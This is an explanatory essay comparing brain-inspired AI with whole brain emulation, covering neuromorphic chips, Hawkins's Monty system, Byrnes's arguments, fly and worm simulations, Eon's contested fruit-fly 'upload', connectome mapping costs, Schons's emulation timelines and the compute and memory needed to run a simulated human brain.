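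Attention, the central operation of today's language models, seems to take mainly its name from the brain. Zador and co-authors (2026) connect it with the way the brain concentrates its limited resources on the inputs that matter. A standard language model does nearly the opposite, because it compares each token with every earlier one before weighting them. A text ten times as long therefore needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Earlier vision programs that processed one small part of a picture at a time worked much more like an eye.

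The 2026 paper also claims that perceptrons, convolutional networks and transformers (the design behind today's language models) all originated in academic research, and that industry only scaled them up. This is wrong about the transformer, which a team at Google developed, and LeCun did his early work on convolutional networks at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. Zador and his 2023 co-authors acknowledge more candidly that although AI still takes guidance from neuroscience, the findings it uses are often decades old. They consider this a missed opportunity, but it could also mean that the easily usable findings came first.

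### What animals still do better

The 2023 paper proposes an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if observers can't tell its behaviour from a real animal's. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. Zador and his co-authors, who include LeCun and Hawkins, argue that abstract thought is a recent addition to much older skills of perception and movement. They expect matching those older skills to be most of the work of building general AI, and the remaining step to human intelligence to be considerably smaller.

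Language models have so far taken these steps out of order. They write software and pass medical licensing exams, as the 2026 paper acknowledges, though no machine can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. This shows that a developer can sell a great deal of intellectual work without a beaver's skills, however hard or useful those skills may be. The embodied route therefore now matters mostly for forecasts about physical work. Even there it has a competitor, because leading robotics groups adapt models trained on internet data for use in robots.

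Zador and colleagues list two further gaps. One is that AI systems stop learning when training ends. A doctor improves with every patient, but an image classifier trained at one hospital performs worse at another with different scanners, and it can't correct itself. They want AI to have several memory systems that learn at different speeds, as the hippocampus and neocortex seem to. In their view, longer inputs, document search and further training are workarounds, because none of them lets a system keep updating its own model of the world.

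They are right about the difference, but it may not matter to a customer. If a developer pools the experience of its model's copies to train the next version, as in Drexler's example of self-driving cars, each hospital still gets a better model, though it has to wait longer. Continual learning is more valuable where the experience is private or changes by the hour, as with a robot in a particular house.

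The remaining gap is in energy efficiency. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, according to Zador and colleagues, while a human brain uses about 20 watts. That energy could run a brain for about 5,700 years. The comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, because a company trains a model once and then serves millions of people with it, and evolution had already done much of the brain's design. But the difference is so large that engineers have spent decades trying to build chips that work more like neurons.

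### Chips that communicate by spikes

In an ordinary network, a layer of 1,000 artificial neurons connected to 1,000 others needs a million multiplications at every step, including multiplications by zero. The neurons on a spiking chip are typically of the integrate-and-fire kind, and each affects its neighbours only when it fires. It then sends a short message with its address. The chip looks up which neurons receive that message and adds the strength of each connection to the receiver's voltage. If 20 of the 1,000 neurons fire in a step, the chip makes 20,000 additions instead of a million multiplications. It usually also keeps the connection strengths beside the circuits that use them, which saves the energy of fetching them from distant memory.

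Brains save even more energy because their neurons rarely fire. A neuron uses several orders of magnitude more energy when it fires than when it stays quiet, and typical cells in the cortex may fire less than once a second. On a chip that updates every millisecond, such a neuron would be active in fewer than one step in a thousand.

The saving disappears when most neurons fire. If 800 of the 1,000 fire, the chip makes 800,000 additions and also has to deliver 800 messages. Spiking chips therefore suit sensors that are often idle, such as a camera that reports only changes in brightness. They suit large language models much less, because most of the neurons are active and a GPU can fetch a parameter once and use it for many requests. Spiking networks are also awkward to train, because a neuron that either fires or doesn't gives gradient descent no useful slope, so engineers have to treat the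 threshold as gradual during training.

The best-known forecast for such hardware came from SyNAPSE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2008. IBM, one of its contractors, announced a long-term goal of building a machine with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that would use one kilowatt and fit into two litres. IBM's TrueNorth chip followed in 2014. Hala Point, the largest system Intel has built from its Loihi 2 chips, went to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024.

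| | Neurons | Synapses | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's goal for SyNAPSE | 10 billion | 100 trillion | 1,000 watts |
| TrueNorth (2014) | 1 million | 256 million | about 0.07 watts |
| Hala Point (2024) | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | up to 2,600 watts |

Hala Point has about a ninth of the neurons IBM aimed for and less than a seven-hundredth of the synapses, and it is the size of a microwave oven. IBM never promised a date, so this isn't strictly a failed prediction. But IBM's own next step suggests that the useful thing to borrow from the brain was keeping memory close to the processing. Its NorthPole chip, presented in 2023, does this, as TrueNorth did, but runs ordinary neural networks without spikes. IBM reported that it recognised about 25 times as many images per unit of energy as a GPU made with comparable manufacturing technology.

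Some neuromorphic hardware has buyers. SpiNNcloud, a company in Dresden, sells machines based on SpiNNaker2, a chip with 152 small conventional processors that can exchange spikes. In 2025 it announced that it had sold Leipzig University a system with about 650,000 of these processors for research on new drugs. That year the Dutch company Innatera launched Pulsar, a small chip with spiking circuits for sensors that must always stay on. These uses are sensible, but their market is tiny compared with the market for GPUs. In their April 2026 research roadmap, Zador and colleagues still listed access to hardware among the things researchers needed.

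### Hawkins's cortical columns

Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded the company Numenta to study the neocortex, makes a more specific proposal than most supporters of NeuroAI. The neocortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain, looks very similar from one region to the next. Vernon Mountcastle suggested that it consists of many copies of one basic circuit, the cortical column. In Hawkins's Thousand Brains Theory, each column learns complete models of objects by combining what it senses with where its sensor is. As a fingertip moves over a mug, a column that receives its input can learn the shape of the whole mug, even though the fingertip touches only a small patch at a time.

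Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) describe in *The Thousand Brains Project* how to turn this theory into a new kind of AI, which they say does not need to simulate spikes. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) tested the first such program, Monty, in *Thousand-Brains Systems*. Monty has modules in place of columns, and each module stores an object as a set of points with positions and features. To recognise something, a module keeps a list of guesses about which object it is touching or seeing, how the object is turned and where on the object the sensor is. Every movement strengthens the evidence for some guesses and weakens it for others.

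Monty can also choose where to move its sensor. Suppose its best guess is a mug and its second-best is a soup can. It lines up the two stored shapes and calculates the distance from each point on the mug to the nearest point on the can. If that distance is 0.2 centimetres on the wall, 0.5 at the rim and 3 at the handle, it moves its sensor to where the handle should be. Several modules can also exchange guesses, corrected for the distance between their sensors, so two modules touching different parts of a mug can reach the same answer without moving.

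Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on 77 household objects in a simulator. Monty learned each object from 14 angles, and the researchers then presented the object from five new ones. They compared Monty with vision transformers, some of which had already trained on 14 million pictures, and report that Monty learns new objects quickly, with little computation and without overwriting what it learned about earlier ones. It avoids overwriting because it stores each new object as points in a new model, whereas a deep network has to store every object in the same parameters.

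These are real advantages, but the test suited Monty. It saw one object at a time with nothing else in view, had exact depth measurements, and could jump straight to the position it had chosen. Leadholm and colleagues tuned the transformers carefully, but trained them without the altered copies of pictures that developers normally use, so that both systems would learn from the same data. It is also unclear whether the method extends beyond objects. Hawkins proposes that the brain also uses spatial frameworks for abstract subjects such as mathematics, but recognising mugs is very weak evidence for that.

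The project is also small. It became an independent nonprofit in January 2025 with seven full-time employees besides its director, Viviane Clay, according to Business Wire. The Thousand Brains Project's *2026/04* (2026), a progress report on the first quarter, mentions 197 merged changes to Monty's code, better modelling of objects made of other objects, and a working prototype in a second physics simulator. Slow progress by such a small team is little evidence of whether the theory is right. Numenta, meanwhile, has chosen to apply what it learned from neuroscience to deep learning. Because Monty builds its models from data, a success for Hawkins might also count as a success for machine learning, though not for deep learning.

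### Byrnes and the race with emulation

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wants to borrow less from the details of the cortex than Hawkins does, and more from the rest of the brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains how he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex and hippocampus, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which provides the goals and rewards. The learning subsystem could learn almost anything, and the steering subsystem determines what it learns. Byrnes expects AI built this way to resemble a known family of reinforcement learning programs, in which one component chooses actions and another uses a model of the world to judge them. The second component would produce several scores instead of one, perhaps for food, pain and company.

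On this view, researchers don't have to understand everything an adult cortex contains. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes compares the task to knowing how to train a convolutional network. Understanding the brain completely would be like also being able to explain every parameter of the trained network and the physics of its chip, which is far more to discover than the training method.

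Byrnes therefore doubts that emulation could come first. Anyone who tries to emulate a brain has to work out how its synapses change, and in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* he argues that they would necessarily learn enough about the brain's learning algorithms to build brain-like AI. Somebody would then presumably build it without waiting for the scans. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) also warns that a push for emulation might produce brain-inspired AI first, and that emulation would probably need more computing power because it has to simulate so many details.

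The usual reply is that copying takes less understanding than designing, as with Hanson's old payroll program. Byrnes associates this view with Hanson and the researcher known as Davidad, and rejects it in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. He argues that nobody knows neurons as exactly as engineers know a processor. So when an emulated brain region behaves oddly, its builders have to find out which of thousands of simplifications caused the fault, which is very hard if they don't know what the region is for.

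Sandberg's rule is that emulation arrives when the last of its requirements is met. Suppose neuroscientists discover the cortex's learning rule in 2045 and its reward signals in 2050, but don't finish measuring all the other cell types until 2065. If brain-inspired AI needs only the learning rule and the reward signals, it can arrive in 2050, fifteen years before emulation. As long as its requirements are a subset of emulation's, it can't arrive later than emulation. But Eth points out that the requirements differ in kind, because brain-inspired AI needs more conceptual understanding and emulation needs more knowledge of details. If designers of brain-inspired AI also need a theory of how the parts work together, and nobody finds it until 2080, emulation arrives first.

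The fruit fly simulation supports the reply a little, since its builders worked mainly from the wiring, without a theory of how a fly thinks. But they reproduced only a single fixed response. Emulation still has the most to do on learning, which is also the ability that AI developers would most like to take from the brain, so the two projects overlap most there. Eth hopes that tiny probes inside living brains could shift the balance towards emulation by measuring synapses as they function, but he acknowledges that the same measurements would also help AI designers.

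Builders of emulations may also be tempted to train the parts they can't measure. If a team knows the wiring of a brain region but not how its synapses change, it can adjust the unknown rules until the model performs well. The result is no longer a faithful copy of anyone, because its ability comes partly from training. It may still be useful, and a company that wanted a product could stop there and sell it.

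Emulation supporters would probably give AI designers further help before they emulated a human. Schons regards accurate brain models as tools for discovering nature's computational solutions, so that engineers can use those solutions elsewhere. The 2008 roadmap places mouse emulation well before human emulation, and a mouse already learns continually, moves skilfully and uses very little energy. In the years between the two, AI developers could record every synapse in a working mouse emulation and repeat any experiment.

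## How far brain simulation has come

Nobody yet has a working emulation of any animal. Neuroscientists have a model that includes almost every neuron in a fruit fly's brain, and another with as many neurons as a human brain. The fly model reproduces a few simple responses, while the human-sized one roughly reproduces the signals a brain scanner picks up. How close either model is to a working brain depends largely on how much of it was measured rather than guessed.

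### Why data is the bottleneck

Zanichelli and colleagues judge the field by how well researchers can record a brain's activity, map its wiring, and run a fitted model in a real or simulated body. All three have improved a lot since the 2008 roadmap, but recording faces physical limits. Electrodes detect single spikes with millisecond precision, but usually from a few thousand neurons at most, and inserting them damages tissue. Calcium imaging, which uses fluorescent markers, can cover about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but it is too slow to separate individual spikes in many neuron types and can't reach cells deep in a large brain.

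The best recordings cover about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of a worm's neurons, and they last for minutes or hours. Recordings of mouse brains are much further behind. Schons assumes that researchers would have to sample each of a mouse's 70 million neurons 200 times a second, or 14 billion measurements a second. Filming a million neurons 20 times a second gives 20 million measurements a second, one seven-hundredth of that number.

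Even a complete recording might not be enough to determine what a model should contain. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to neuron C and always fire together, and C's voltage rises by 10 millivolts each time. A might contribute all 10 millivolts, or A and B might contribute 5 each, and the recording would be the same. To find out, an experimenter has to silence A and see what happens to C. Optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light, allows such experiments, but modeling a large brain would require an enormous number of them.

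The worm *C. elegans* is the best evidence that data matters more than computing power. It has 302 neurons, and researchers published its wiring in 1986. According to Schons, a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons. If computers or wiring diagrams had been the main obstacle, researchers could have simulated the worm accurately decades ago. But the worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and researchers can record less than a third of its neurons while it crawls freely. Larger models strain computers' memory, but more memory wouldn't supply the missing measurements.

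### The worm and the fly

The table lists four prominent models. The two largest have no measured wiring diagram at all.

| Model | Neurons | Source of the wiring | What the team tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, BAAIWorm (2024) | 136 of 302 | Connectomes of real worms | Zigzag crawling towards food |
| Fly brain (2024) | About 140,000, nearly the whole brain | Connectome of a female fly | Responses to taste and touch |
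| Mouse cortex on Fugaku (2025) | About 9 million of the brain's 70 million | Generated from data on cell types and links between regions | Whether a supercomputer could run it |
| Human brain, Fudan University (2024) | 86 billion | Estimated from an MRI scan | Match with scanner signals |

BAAIWorm, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, models each neuron as many compartments with ion channels. Its builders had detailed electrical recordings for only a few cells and had to apply them to the rest. They then adjusted the strengths of the connections until the activity of pairs of neurons rose and fell together as it does in real worms. The model moves a soft virtual body with 96 muscles, and each movement changes what the sensory neurons detect. It leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons, its synapses stay fixed, and it doesn't represent any particular worm. *From small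 brains to smart machines*, a review of worm research for AI, presents this kind of model as a template for small, robust networks that could steer robots. Such a robot would be brain-inspired AI and wouldn't require a simulation of the whole worm.

The fly model, the Berkeley simulation that responded to simulated sugar, uses much simpler neurons but covers nearly the whole brain. Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built it from integrate-and-fire neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections. As Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains, every neuron received the same threshold, the same time constant and the same synaptic delay. The strength of each connection was simply

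strength = c × sign × number of synapses

The sign is positive if the sending neuron excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them. Shiu's team inferred it from the chemical that each neuron probably releases. The constant c is the same throughout the brain, and the team found it by trial and error. If c were 0.3 millivolts and one neuron had 20 excitatory synapses onto another, each spike in the first would raise the second's voltage by 6 millivolts. In a real fly, synapses can differ in strength, and a wiring diagram doesn't record those differences.

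When Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-sensing or water-sensing neurons in this crude model, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to those tastes and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which cells in the feeding region would make a motor neuron fire, and the team confirmed this by using light to activate the same cells in living flies. Activating the touch neurons of the model's antennae produced activity in the small circuit that makes a fly groom them. The model had only one strength constant for the whole brain, which left little room to tune it towards these answers, so its correct predictions are good evidence that the fly's wiring carries a lot of information about what its circuits do.

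However, the predictions concern short, largely inborn responses. The model has no hunger, hormones or learning, and most of its neurons did not fire during the feeding test. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* recalls that Eve Marder and Cori Bargmann asked in 2013 what researchers would need to know besides the connections. Predicting a fly's response to sugar required surprisingly little else, but predicting the behavior of a fly that has just eaten, or has learned to avoid a smell, probably requires much more.

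### Did Eon upload a fly?

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks to some food, stops to clean itself and then eats, while a model of its brain flickers beside it. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), described the fly as a real uploaded animal with "91% behavior accuracy". He didn't explain what the 91 percent measured, and the company left the figure out of the technical account it published two days later.

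That account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more careful. Eon connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body with 87 joints that other researchers had built. When a virtual leg touches sugar, the program activates the matching taste neurons and lets the activity spread through the brain model. It then reads a small, hand-picked set of output neurons, most of them descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body. It converts their activity into simple commands, which controllers in the virtual body carry out. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again 15 milliseconds later.

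| Behaviour | What the brain model supplied | What the body's controllers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | A signal for forward speed | The timing and position of six legs |
| Turning | A signal for direction | The leg movements that turn the body |
| Grooming | A signal to groom when virtual dust activates touch neurons | The strokes of the forelegs |
| Feeding | Activity in a motor neuron for the mouthparts when the fly tastes sugar | The feeding movement |
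| Vision | Activity in visual neurons, with little effect on behaviour | Nothing |

The brain model therefore selected which behaviours the controllers performed. The walking controller had learned to imitate real flies before Eon connected the brain model to it. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn the brain's commands into leg movements. Eon's fly lacks these neurons because the map Eon used covers only the brain. Eon's engineers also set by hand how strongly a neuron's activity should affect, for instance, the speed of a turn.

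*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on the demonstration, argues that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the brain model and told the body to groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk. This is the most damaging criticism because it depends only on facts Eon has published. The brain model did carry the signal from the taste neurons to the feeding neuron through measured wiring, but Shiu and colleagues had already shown that in 2024 without a body, so the video adds useful engineering and very little evidence about brains.

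In another criticism, *The digital sphinx*, Brunton and colleagues (2026) connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body. They fed signals from the fly's legs into the worm's sensory neurons at random, then used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network that translated the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The virtual fly walked very realistically, but worms have no legs, so this is not evidence of how either animal moves. The trained network had done all the learning, and Brunton and colleagues expect that a randomly wired network could have replaced the worm model.

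How far this applies to Eon is less clear. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon's own account describes hand-chosen connections and controllers trained by imitation. If Eon's account is right, a random network wouldn't do equally well, because it would send the grooming signal when dust lands on the antennae only by chance. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested to The Transmitter that the experiment be repeated with a randomly connected brain. But Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that Eon hadn't published enough detail to show whether its fly was more accurate than one with such a brain.

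Some of Eon's own advisers were unhappy too. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, who had privately advised the company against claiming an upload without very good evidence. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the fly isn't a full copy and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". Shiu also co-wrote *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. The simulated fly seems to fall short of that project's minimum requirements, which include diverse cell types, because all its neurons have the same electrical properties. Carboncopies responded by calling for agreed success criteria, which would let people settle disputes over the word "upload" by testing the model.

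The missing nerve cord may soon be less of a problem. In 2026 the Janelia Research Campus, with help from Google, released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, with over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Programmers quickly used it to play video games. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most of them lacked a full loop from sensing to movement. The programmer who made a version for the rhythm game Beat Saber said it had learned one track and couldn't play others. Several programmers had trained a flexible program on top of the map, so the map itself contributed little, as in Brunton's sphinx.

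### Larger brains with guessed wiring

Simulating a mouse brain seems to require more than scaling up the fly simulation, although Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross wrote that the question for a mouse is now "one of scale, not of kind", as Futurism reported. The method used for the fly needs a map of the brain's wiring, and nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. Mineault also points out that wiring drives function in flies, whose brains are very alike, whereas learning drives much of it in the mammalian cortex. A simulation that copied a mouse's wiring but gave all synapses of the same sign the same strength might therefore lose most of what the mouse had learned.

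Researchers have mapped about one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which is 0.2 percent of the brain and contains some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The Allen Institute in Seattle, which helped map it, says scientists also have a model of 230,000 neurons in the visual cortex. Modellers have to invent the connections to go further.

In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions presented a simulation of the entire mouse cortex on Fugaku, a supercomputer in Kobe. It had about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Each neuron was modeled in detail, with many compartments, but the team generated the wiring from databases of cell types and of connections between regions. Simulating one second of activity took roughly half a minute. The simulation was a successful test of software and hardware, but the model had no body, produced no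 mouse behavior, and lacked plasticity.

Fudan University's model is larger still but much less detailed. Its builders ran 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 GPUs, taking ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. Schons explains that they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers. A typical unit in such a scan is a cube of cortex two millimetres across, which holds more than 100,000 neurons, and the scan can't show how they connect. The team also gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

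The team compared the model with brain scans taken at rest and during a visual task, and reported a close match at rest. But it had adjusted the model to fit scans, and each scanner signal averages over a huge number of cells, so many different wirings would produce nearly the same signals. The model's neuron count, which headlines tend to lead with, is therefore not very informative.

According to The Transmitter, Stanford's planned digital twin will be a general-purpose model trained on brain imaging. It won't estimate the brain's wiring. It might predict a person's brain signals better than Fudan's model does, because training can use any pattern in the data and doesn't have to work through simulated neurons. But Zanichelli and colleagues point out that non-invasive scans lack the detail emulation needs, and more hours of scanning won't make single neurons visible. If Stanford's project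 produced a useful AI system, it would be a success for machine learning trained on brain data.

### Why learning is the hardest part

BAAIWorm, the fly model and the Fugaku simulation all have fixed synapses, so they can respond to an input but are not lastingly changed by it. Andregg admitted that Eon's fly cannot form long-term memories. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models' plasticity on a separate scale, which runs from completely static networks to ones in which connections grow and disappear.

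Modellers do have equations for plasticity. One of the best known says that a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one:

relative change = A × e^(−Δt/τ)

Here Δt is the delay between the two spikes, A is the largest possible change, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades with delay. With A at 1 percent, τ at 20 milliseconds and a delay of 10 milliseconds, each pair of spikes strengthens the synapse by about 0.6 percent. After 100 pairs it is 83 percent stronger. If the true value of A is half a percent, the synapse should be only 35 percent stronger. The error keeps growing as the model runs, so a simulation that looks right for a minute can be badly wrong after a day. Real synapses also stop strengthening at some point, so the model needs another rule and more measurements.

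To measure such rules across a brain, researchers would have to see the same synapses before and after the animal learned something. Electron microscopy needs a dead, sliced brain, so it can show each synapse only once. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue first, also destroys it. Researchers can compare trained animals with untrained ones, but no two brains are identical, so a difference may not come from the training. They can also watch synapses in a living animal through a microscope, but only in a tiny share of the brain at once.

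Learning also depends on many processes that a wiring diagram doesn't show. Some changes at a synapse last only seconds, while longer-lasting ones involve new proteins and, over days, new connections. Sleep, stress, hormones and drugs affect all these changes. To model them, researchers need to know which molecules are present at each synapse, and electron microscopes show very little of that.

### What a wiring diagram costs

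Researchers have made much more progress on how brains are wired than on how they learn. Mapping the first worm's wiring cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, or some $5 million for the whole animal. For flies and zebrafish larvae, the cost has fallen to roughly $100 per neuron. Mammals are still far more expensive to map because their neurons are bigger and have more branches. A person needs 20 to 30 minutes to check the tracing of a fly neuron, but can need 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron.

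Most of that work is correcting two kinds of mistake. Tracing software may split one neuron into several pieces, or merge pieces of different neurons into one. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, and that correcting the mistakes would cost another $7–21 billion. The project would take up to 17 years.

PATHFINDER, a tool from Google Research, aims to reduce the larger cost, which is human checking. Its neural network was trained on thousands of checked neurons to recognize the shapes of real ones, including how they branch and curve. When the software proposes to join two fragments, the network assesses whether the result is plausible and rejects most of the wrong joins that a person would otherwise have to catch. Schons reports that this reduces human checking about 80-fold. Dividing Wellcome's estimate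 by 80 gives $90–260 million, about as much as the imaging would cost. If the improvement holds for a whole brain, a mouse connectome would go from being too expensive for anyone to fund to costing about as much as a large scientific instrument.

Two other techniques could lower the cost further. Expansion microscopy can enlarge tissue about twentyfold with a polymer like the one in nappies, so that researchers can see synapses with cheaper light microscopes. They can also stain the expanded tissue to show particular proteins, which provides some of the missing chemical information. The research nonprofit E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of protein labels, so that software can recognise fragments of the same cell by their colours. Schons thinks researchers could use all three techniques to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, although later in the essay he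 estimates that the first map would cost in the low hundreds of millions.

Schons estimates that, at current equipment prices, mapping the first human brain would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. He gets these figures by multiplying his mouse estimate by 1,000. The largest human sample mapped so far is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Storing the images of a whole human brain would take more than two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes, before compression.

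All of these estimates extrapolate from small samples. The US National Institutes of Health is funding a project to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, which will be a much better test of them. The fall in cost from worm to fly is established, but until that project is done, mapping a mouse brain for $100 million remains a reasonable hope.

### Schons's dates

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including those in related neuroscience, hardware and software. Schons thinks about $100 million would pay for a serious attempt to emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together invest that much in about an hour at their rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026.

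He gives the following dates for the first convincing emulations. The fly and zebrafish estimate runs three to eight years from early 2026.

| Brain | Date | Date with his margin of error | Cost | Cost with his margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or zebrafish larva | 2029–2034 | – | About $100 million | – |
| Mouse | 2030s | 2040s | About $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Human | Late 2040s | Late 2060s to late 2090s | Tens of billions | Hundreds of billions |

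Schons bases these figures on trends and on conversations with more than 50 researchers. He calls them optimistic, and the mouse and human dates assume that the small-brain project succeeds. In May 2026, the Allen Institute also gave three to eight years for the fly and zebrafish and "a few decades" for humans. But it was describing the report that Schons led and one of the institute's own researchers helped write, so its estimates are hardly independent support.

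If the first fly emulation works only in 2034, a mouse emulation in the 2030s would have to follow within about five years. In that time, researchers would have to scan a brain with 500 times as many neurons and find a way to infer how those neurons behave, because they can't record them all. Schons calls such inference speculative. The late end of his range for mice therefore seems more likely than the early end.

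He also expects the first human emulation to be generic, because its builders will have to combine data from many people. Such an emulation would still have to learn a profession, so it would depend on the plasticity that today's models leave out.

### How much AI could speed this up

PATHFINDER shows that AI can already remove a major obstacle. More capable systems could take over the remaining checks on traced neurons, write better simulation software and choose the experiment that would best distinguish two models. They might also learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and proteins. For mammals this would be the most valuable contribution, because it could replace recordings that nobody knows how to make. But to train such a system, researchers need to measure both structure and activity in the same neurons, and they need many of them. A collaboration between Harvard, Janelia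 and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva and then scanned the same brain. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and checking the wiring has taken longer than any other part.

Schons doubts that AI will shorten his timelines dramatically, because so much of the work is physical. Suppose a programme needs 8 years of analysis and 12 years of laboratory work, which have to happen in sequence. If AI makes the analysis 100 times faster, it takes about a month, but the programme still takes just over 12 years unless the laboratory work also speeds up.

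More money can speed up part of the laboratory work. A thousand microscopes can scan a brain faster than twenty, and robots could handle the slices. If AI systems could run such a laboratory, the shortage of trained people would also matter much less, and a field of 500 researchers might grow very quickly. Schons's scepticism seems too strong, at least for a future in which AI can do most of what a neuroscientist does. In his own example, the estimated cost of a mouse brain map fell from billions of dollars to perhaps a few hundred million in three years, which suggests that estimates in this field can change fast.

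Other steps would stay slow however good the software was. Chemicals need time to soak through tissue. Neurons grown in a dish take weeks or months to mature. To learn how a mouse's memories change over a month, researchers have to wait a month, and studying a hundred mice at once gives them better data but not a faster answer. Rules about experiments on human brain tissue would also remain.

The order of the work also limits its speed. Researchers learn from a fly emulation which details matter, and use this to decide what to measure in a mouse and later in a person. A team could scan a human brain first, but if it found that the model needed data on a protein nobody had stained for, it would have to start again with another brain.

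## What running a simulated brain would cost

Even if the laboratory work produces an accurate model of a human brain, its owner will still have to pay to run it. Customers will compare the price with what it would cost to have a person or a trained model do the same work. The society of emulated workers that Hanson describes depends on their being cheaper than human ones.

The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 processors comparable to the H100, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and would cost about $40,000 an hour to run. An AI model wrote most of the appendices containing the calculation, so the figures need checking. Most of the arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions about memory are optimistic and the prices are out of date.

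### Counting the operations

Zanichelli and colleagues work out two scenarios for a running brain. In the more detailed one, every neuron has five compartments with their own voltages and ion channels, and every synapse has a supply of transmitter that runs down with use and then recovers. The computer recalculates all of this every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times per second of brain time. According to the memo, the data files published with their report put one update at 345 operations for a neuron and 8 for a synapse. For 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, this gives:

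neurons: 86 × 10^9 × 10,000 × 345 = 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s

synapses: 170 × 10^12 × 10,000 × 8 = 1.36 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The sum is 1.39 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which rounds to the 1.4 × 10^19 quoted in the memo. Synapses account for 98 percent of it, so the total depends mostly on the number of synapses, which nobody knows exactly. The figure of 170 trillion works out to about 2,000 per neuron, but Schons's comparison of Fudan University's model with a real brain implies 3,000 to 6,000. That would make the total 1.5 to 3 times as high.

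The number of processors needed depends on which of their circuits the simulation can use. An H100 has circuits for multiplying large matrices, which perform almost 1,000 trillion operations a second and suit trained networks very well. A brain's connections are scattered and irregular, so a simulation mostly has to use the ordinary circuits, which perform about 67 trillion. It would need 207,000 processors using the ordinary circuits, compared with 14,000 if it could use the matrix circuits.

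Zanichelli and colleagues write that Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s, could run a human emulation. They put its speed at over 100 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is the speed of its matrix circuits. Its ordinary circuits would reach 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about half of what the detailed scenario needs. They also leave out the computation needed to fit the model to data beforehand, because they found no reliable way to estimate it.

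### Why memory matters more than arithmetic

In the detailed scenario, each synapse takes up 16 bytes of memory, which makes 2.7 million gigabytes for the whole brain. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so holding the synapses takes 34,000 of them. Each H100 reads about 3,000 gigabytes a second, so it takes 27 milliseconds to read its whole memory once, but the simulation has to do this every 0.1 milliseconds. The 34,000 processors would therefore run the brain about 270 times slower than real time, and it would take 9 million to keep up.

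Programmers can avoid most of this work with event-driven simulation. Between spikes a synapse changes in a predictable way, so the program can ignore it until the next spike arrives and then calculate the whole change at once. If neurons fire once a second on average, each synapse needs one update of about 100 operations every second instead of 10,000 updates of 8 operations each, which is 800 times less arithmetic for the synapses. The neurons still need constant updates because their voltages never stop changing. The total is 3.1 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 4,700 H100s. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a saving of several orders of magnitude even in this scenario, but the work on the neurons limits it to a factor of 47.

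Event-driven simulation doesn't reduce the memory needed, however, and a brain that learns needs more. Long-term plasticity, which neither scenario includes, would add 16 bytes per synapse by the memo's estimate. Storing some of the other quantities less precisely saves 6 bytes, which brings the total to 26 bytes per synapse, or 4.4 petabytes. Holding that much would take about 55,000 H100s.

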